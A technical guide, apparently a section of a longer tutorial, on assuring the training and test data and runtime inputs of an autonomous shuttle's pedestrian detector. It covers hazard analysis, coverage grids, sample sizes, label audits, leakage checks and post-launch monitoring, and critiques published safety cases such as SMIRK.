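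System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) includes the people and organisations around the vehicle. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), analysts work backward from losses to safety constraints, then to the controllers that enforce those constraints and how those controllers could fail. One constraint is that the shuttle must not drive faster than its detection range allows. Suppose a control-room operator enforces this by lowering the speed limit in heavy rain, but relies on a weather report that updates hourly. The shuttle could then drive through a downpour at full speed for almost an hour, a problem that inspecting the training images would not reveal.

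Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods. They consider HAZOP and STPA most useful while a team writes requirements and designs the dataset, and fault trees and FMEA most useful during design and collection. A small team could reasonably start with HAZOP for the dataset and STPA for the service, because neither needs a list of known failures.

### Step 2: build a coverage grid

The team next divides the operational design domain (ODD) into conditions that could affect detection.

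| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight; street lamps; unlit |
| Weather | Dry; light rain; heavy rain |
| Pedestrian | Adult on foot; child; wheelchair user; person pushing a pram or cart |
| Distance | Under 15 m; 15–30 m; 30–45 m |

These levels give 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 cells. By the zero-failure formula explained earlier, if the system handles 299 independent cases in a cell without a miss, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate in that cell is below 1%. Testing every cell to this standard takes 32,292 cases.

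Frames of the same pedestrian do not count as separate cases. At ten frames a second, someone in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames, so six people would supply 300. If the detector fails to recognise one person's unusual coat, it will probably fail in most of that person's frames. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike the results are within one person's frames, from 0 to 1. With 300 frames, 50 per person and a ρ of 0.9, the result is about 7.

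One pedestrian can count once in each distance band, since the bands are separate cells. If every pedestrian passes through all three bands, the team needs at least 10,764 pedestrians instead of 32,292. The team should also record them on many different days and streets, because people recorded on the same evening share the same rain and lighting.

As with the mileage tests described earlier, even a good detector will sometimes fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.1% in every cell, ten times better than required, it will fail in about 28 of the 108 cells. A cell with one miss needs 473 cases to support the same claim. The team should decide before testing when it will extend a test, because adding cases until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad detector to pass.

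About five cells would pass by chance even if the true miss rate were exactly 1% everywhere. A 1% miss rate may also be too high for a busy crossing, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases per cell.

Few teams can afford the same effort in every cell, so they should start where the risk is highest. A simple estimate is

risk = encounters per year × miss rate × harm per miss

Suppose the shuttles meet 100,000 adults a year at 30–45 metres in dry daylight and miss 0.1% of them. They also meet 500 children a year at 15–30 metres on unlit streets in heavy rain, and early trials suggest that they miss 20%. Each cell produces 100 misses a year, but misses at the shorter distance lead to faster impacts. Improvements are also easier to demonstrate in the rare cell, because showing that a new detector has at least halved the miss rate takes only 29 cases without a miss for the children,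 compared with about 6,000 for the adults.

Pairwise testing also saves effort by covering every pair of conditions rather than every full combination. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, used it to reduce 2,430 combinations to 25 test scenarios. In the shuttle's grid, 12 well-chosen cells would cover every pair. The other 24 combinations of light, weather and pedestrian type would go untested, so the team could miss a failure that occurs only with children in heavy rain on unlit streets. Pairwise testing is therefore better for finding faults early than for supporting a claim that the detector is safe.

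A grid also shows only the conditions that someone put in it. Sahu and Carlan measured pairwise coverage in a set of railway images and found 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The images included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. When the researchers added synthetic fog, the model's score for marking out the track and other parts of the scene fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Their coverage measure also counts a pair as covered even if it appears in only one image.

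The shuttle's grid has similar omissions. For example, people carry umbrellas in the rain, and these can hide their heads and shoulders. The team should review surprising failures in trials and add a dimension when several have the same cause.

### Step 3: audit the labels

To estimate how many labels are wrong, auditors pick random frames from different drives. They mark every pedestrian before looking at the existing labels, because a sample of only those labels would leave out pedestrians who were never labeled. They continue until they have checked 1,000 labels, counting each missing label as an error.

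The auditors also need a definition of an error. SMIRK's data requirements provide a measurable one for boxes. Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so.

Suppose the auditors find 12 errors, a rate of 1.2%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for this rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

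With p = 0.012, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. A dataset with 200,000 labels would therefore contain roughly 1,400 to 4,200 errors.

The team then weights the errors by their likely consequences.

| Error | Number | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box slightly too large | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Box too small or in the wrong place | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| No label on a pedestrian within 39 m | 2 | 100 | 200 |

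The two missing labels account for 84% of the weighted total. The weights are judgements, so the team should check whether its priorities change under other plausible values. If a missing label counted only 20 times as much as a slightly large box, missing labels would still rank first, but by a narrow margin.

Two errors are too few to measure the rate of missing labels precisely. The confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.7%, and an overall rate can also hide errors concentrated in particular conditions. If both missing labels were among the sample's 40 pedestrians seen at night in the rain, the error rate in those conditions would be 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 17%. The team should therefore audit more rainy night scenes before it spends money on correcting boxes that are slightly too large.

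The team also needs to find the cause of each serious error, since correcting one label does not prevent the next mistake. Saeeda and colleagues list 18 annotation problems that can serve as a checklist. Practitioners who reviewed the list compared it to an FMEA and considered it useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers. If both missing pedestrians had umbrellas, for example, the team could check whether the instructions told annotators how to label someone whose head they cannot see.

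### Step 4: check for leakage

The team first makes sure that no drive has frames in both the training and test data. It can then search for near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes slightly. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that compares these codes to find possible leakage between training and test images. This method will probably not find the same pedestrian photographed from another side, so the team also needs records of the date, place and vehicle.

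Whether the test may use streets from the training data depends on the claim being tested. Abbaspour and colleagues report that two public mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, include the same places in their training and test sets, and that performance fell significantly when researchers separated the places. If the shuttle will serve only one route, testing on that route is fair as long as the days and pedestrians are new. If the operator plans to add streets, the test must include streets absent from the training data.

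*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a strict separation of data. SMIRK's developers kept frames from the same video sequence together when they split data between training and validation. They used different simulated people in the development, internal test and verification data. Engineers from a company that had not built the model carried out the verification.

Repeated testing can leak information even if no image appears twice. Suppose the team tests 20 versions of its detector on the same 299 cases and keeps any version that passes. If every version has a true miss rate of 1% and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The real chance is lower because similar versions make similar mistakes. The team should still log every use of the test data and keep a final set that it uses only once.

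### Step 5: check the data the shuttle receives while driving

A well-tested detector still needs good operational data. For each input, the team sets a maximum acceptable error and decides what the shuttle does when the error exceeds it.

Engineers can often distinguish a misaligned sensor from a wrong timestamp because, as in the earlier examples, the error from misalignment grows with distance, while the error from a wrong timestamp grows with speed. Schmitt and colleagues recommend checking the alignment of lidar and stereo cameras by comparing their depth measurements.

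They also recommend storing and resending messages lost between a sensor and the computer. This works well for training recordings but could be dangerous in a moving shuttle. At 50 km/h, the shuttle travels more than 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a message that arrives that late describes an outdated scene. The software must therefore check both whether a reading arrived and when the sensor took it.

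Schmitt and colleagues suggest detecting dirt on a sensor by comparing its current readings with an earlier baseline. A shuttle on a fixed route can do this at every stop. If its camera can no longer read a sign 40 metres from the stop, the lens may be dirty or the rain too heavy. The shuttle should slow down in either case, even before the cause is identified.

A map's age is a poor measure of whether it is correct. A map made yesterday is wrong if workers closed a lane this morning. The shuttle should compare the map with what its lidar detects, report any differences, and stop using the affected section until someone has checked it.

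The positioning system needs to report a protection level, which is a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. If the shuttle is 2.2 metres wide and its lane is 3.2 metres wide, it has 50 cm to spare on each side. A protection level of 80 cm is therefore too large for steering by position alone, even if the reported position happens to be exact.

The team can test these checks by introducing faults on a closed track. It might turn a camera by one degree, delay the lidar data, load an old map or gradually shift the reported position. To pass, the shuttle must respond before the fault could cause a collision, and logging a warning does not count as a response.

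### Step 6: monitor the service and decide what to change

After launch, the team records how many pedestrians the shuttle meets in each cell. If encounters at night in heavy rain are three times as common as the team assumed, the estimated risk in those cells triples, even if the detector works as expected. The records omit any pedestrian whom every sensor missed, so footage from fixed cameras at a few crossings would provide an independent count.

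Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish signals available immediately, such as a change in the model's confidence, from performance measurements that need labels. The immediate signals can miss many failures, as the trials of runtime monitors showed, so the team also needs to label a regular sample. If it checks 100 encounters in a week and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 3%. A weekly sample can reveal a sudden collapse, but a small decline may take months to detect.

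The system should be reassessed, without waiting for the statistics, after any serious miss and after changes such as a new camera model, a software update, a route extension or a new annotation supplier. Schmitt and colleagues recommend keeping an earlier software version to return to, and advise against letting a model learn while in service, because its new behaviour would be untested. Reverting can undo a bad update, but it will not help if the streets have changed.

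When a cell fails, the team can collect more data, add a safeguard or narrow the ODD. Suppose the detector misses 4 of 60 children at 30–45 metres on unlit streets in heavy rain. More training data will help only if the model lacks examples. To find out, the team can retrain it on only half of its existing examples from these conditions. If the miss rate rises sharply, further examples will probably reduce it. If it hardly changes, the camera may record too little light, and a better sensor or a street lamp would help more.

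If the whole fleet meets 20 such children a month, collecting 299 new test cases will take about 15 months. A separate lidar-based brake could reduce the risk sooner, but the team must test it in the same rainy conditions.

Lowering the speed limit works immediately. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs only about 16 metres to stop, so it no longer has to detect pedestrians beyond 30 metres. A 30 km/h limit on unlit streets in heavy rain removes four cells and their 1,196 test cases from the grid. The shuttle should measure light levels directly instead of relying on a map of street lamps, because a lamp can fail. In this example, the best choice is to lower the limit now and restore it only after the detector has passed the missing tests.

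### What published examples leave out

The requirements in the worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm are easy to check but do little to ensure coverage. Besides the 70% limit on how much of a pedestrian may be hidden, the training and validation data must include at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Ten thousand fully annotated daytime images of fully visible adults would meet these requirements, with no children, wheelchair users or night scenes.

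The example's test cases check whether software applies the rules correctly. For example, a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. Reviewers must also confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the example gives no calculation for this. A separate requirement sets a minimum of 2,200 real-world test frames. If these came from video with 50 frames per pedestrian, they would show only 44 people, little more than one for each of the shuttle's 36 combinations of light, weather and pedestrian type.

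Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that experts list known weaknesses, such as mistaking shadows for obstacles, and add synthetic examples to the test data. A better requirement for the shuttle would combine this approach with the grid. It would require 299 separately encountered pedestrians in each priority cell, including at least 60 who are more than half hidden, and none from a drive used in training.

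Hawkins's stop-sign example for the British Standards Institution has the stronger link between hazard and data described earlier, but it does not show how well its dataset covers the required conditions. The table meant to show how the images are distributed across those conditions contains only dashes. Hawkins reports that there were too few images with heavy rain and that developers added synthetic ones, but does not give the number of either.

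In the example, Hawkins also accepts images from a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution. He doesn't consider the camera's position on the vehicle, which he lists as part of relevance. In verification, the chosen model meets its required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. An operator would need to know what visibility in metres this represents before deciding when the car must stop driving.

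*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* provides the most evidence of these examples. SMIRK's developers linked each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports, and deliberately removed the vague word "sufficient" from requirements they adapted from earlier work. They also published results for separate groups of pedestrians, which can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the overall pass.

The verification data contain 208,884 images but only three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The model had trained on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. When the developers switched on the check for unfamiliar input, the number of images in which the system missed the woman rose from 74 to 87, while the number in which it missed the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600.

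All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If the three people appear equally often at that range, the system missed the worker in between 8% and 9% of those images. The safety case allows at most 7%, but applies this limit to all pedestrians together, and the combined rate was 3.2%. The system would probably have failed if the limit had applied to each type of pedestrian separately. In simulated driving, SMIRK still braked for the worker in all four main test scenarios that included him, so the misses did not cause a collision there.

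Hidden pedestrians are another weak point. With the check switched on, SMIRK missed 22% of them, but this group has only 1,031 images. The developers counted pedestrians as hidden when the edge of the image cut them off, so the result is weak evidence of how well SMIRK would detect someone stepping out from behind a parked car. The safety case also covers only simulated rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian present.

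The template by Schmitt and colleagues covers more of the development process than the other examples, but not every remedy addresses the fault it is paired with. For delays in importing data, they recommend checks of accuracy and completeness, which would not make the data arrive sooner. The template is a useful list of questions, but it has no results yet, and Schmitt and colleagues say they still need to demonstrate the method on a real case.

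Sahu and Carlan tested whether looking for gaps reveals failures. In addition to the railway images, they studied a stop-sign detector trained for German roads. Synthetic snow raised its miss rate from 3.3% to 32.6%. After a runtime monitor removed suspicious images, the miss rate in snow was 7.9%. But this figure excludes the images the monitor rejected, and if one of those contains a stop sign, the car still has no information about the sign.

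None of the five examples shows every step from a hazard to a justified number of independent cases in each condition. The shuttle's team could combine SMIRK's separate results and strict data split with Hawkins's chain of requirements, Torc's list of process failures, and Sahu and Carlan's search for missing conditions. The team would still have to calculate its own sample sizes.

### Table of checks

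| Question | Evidence needed | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each data requirement address a hazard? | A written chain from accident to detection distance to data | A round number with no calculation behind it | Repeat the hazard analysis |
| Do the data cover the ODD? | Number of separate encounters in each cell | Totals that count only frames | Collect data for the riskiest cells first |
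| Does the grid omit a condition? | Review of surprising failures in trials | Several failures with the same unlisted feature | Add a dimension and retest |
| Are the labels accurate enough? | Random audit with confidence intervals, split by condition | Serious errors concentrated in one condition | Correct the instructions, then relabel |
| Is the test independent? | Records of drives, dates and places, and a log of every test run | A much lower score on new recordings | Build a new test set |
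| Do the sensors agree in space and time? | Trials with deliberate calibration and timing faults | An offset that grows with distance or speed | Slow or stop, then recalibrate |
| Can the sensors see far enough? | Regular checks against known objects | A familiar sign that the camera can no longer read | Reduce speed and clean the sensor |
| Is the map still correct? | Comparison with current lidar readings | A closed lane or missing road edge | Avoid the section until someone has checked it |
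| Is the position reliable? | Protection level compared with the room in the lane | A possible error larger than the spare room | Slow down and use other sensors, or stop |
| Have conditions changed since the assessment? | Encounter counts and regular labelled samples | A condition much more common than expected | Recalculate the risk and retest |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Miss rates by condition and tests of the safeguards | A detector and backup that fail in the same weather | Lower the speed limit or narrow the ODD |
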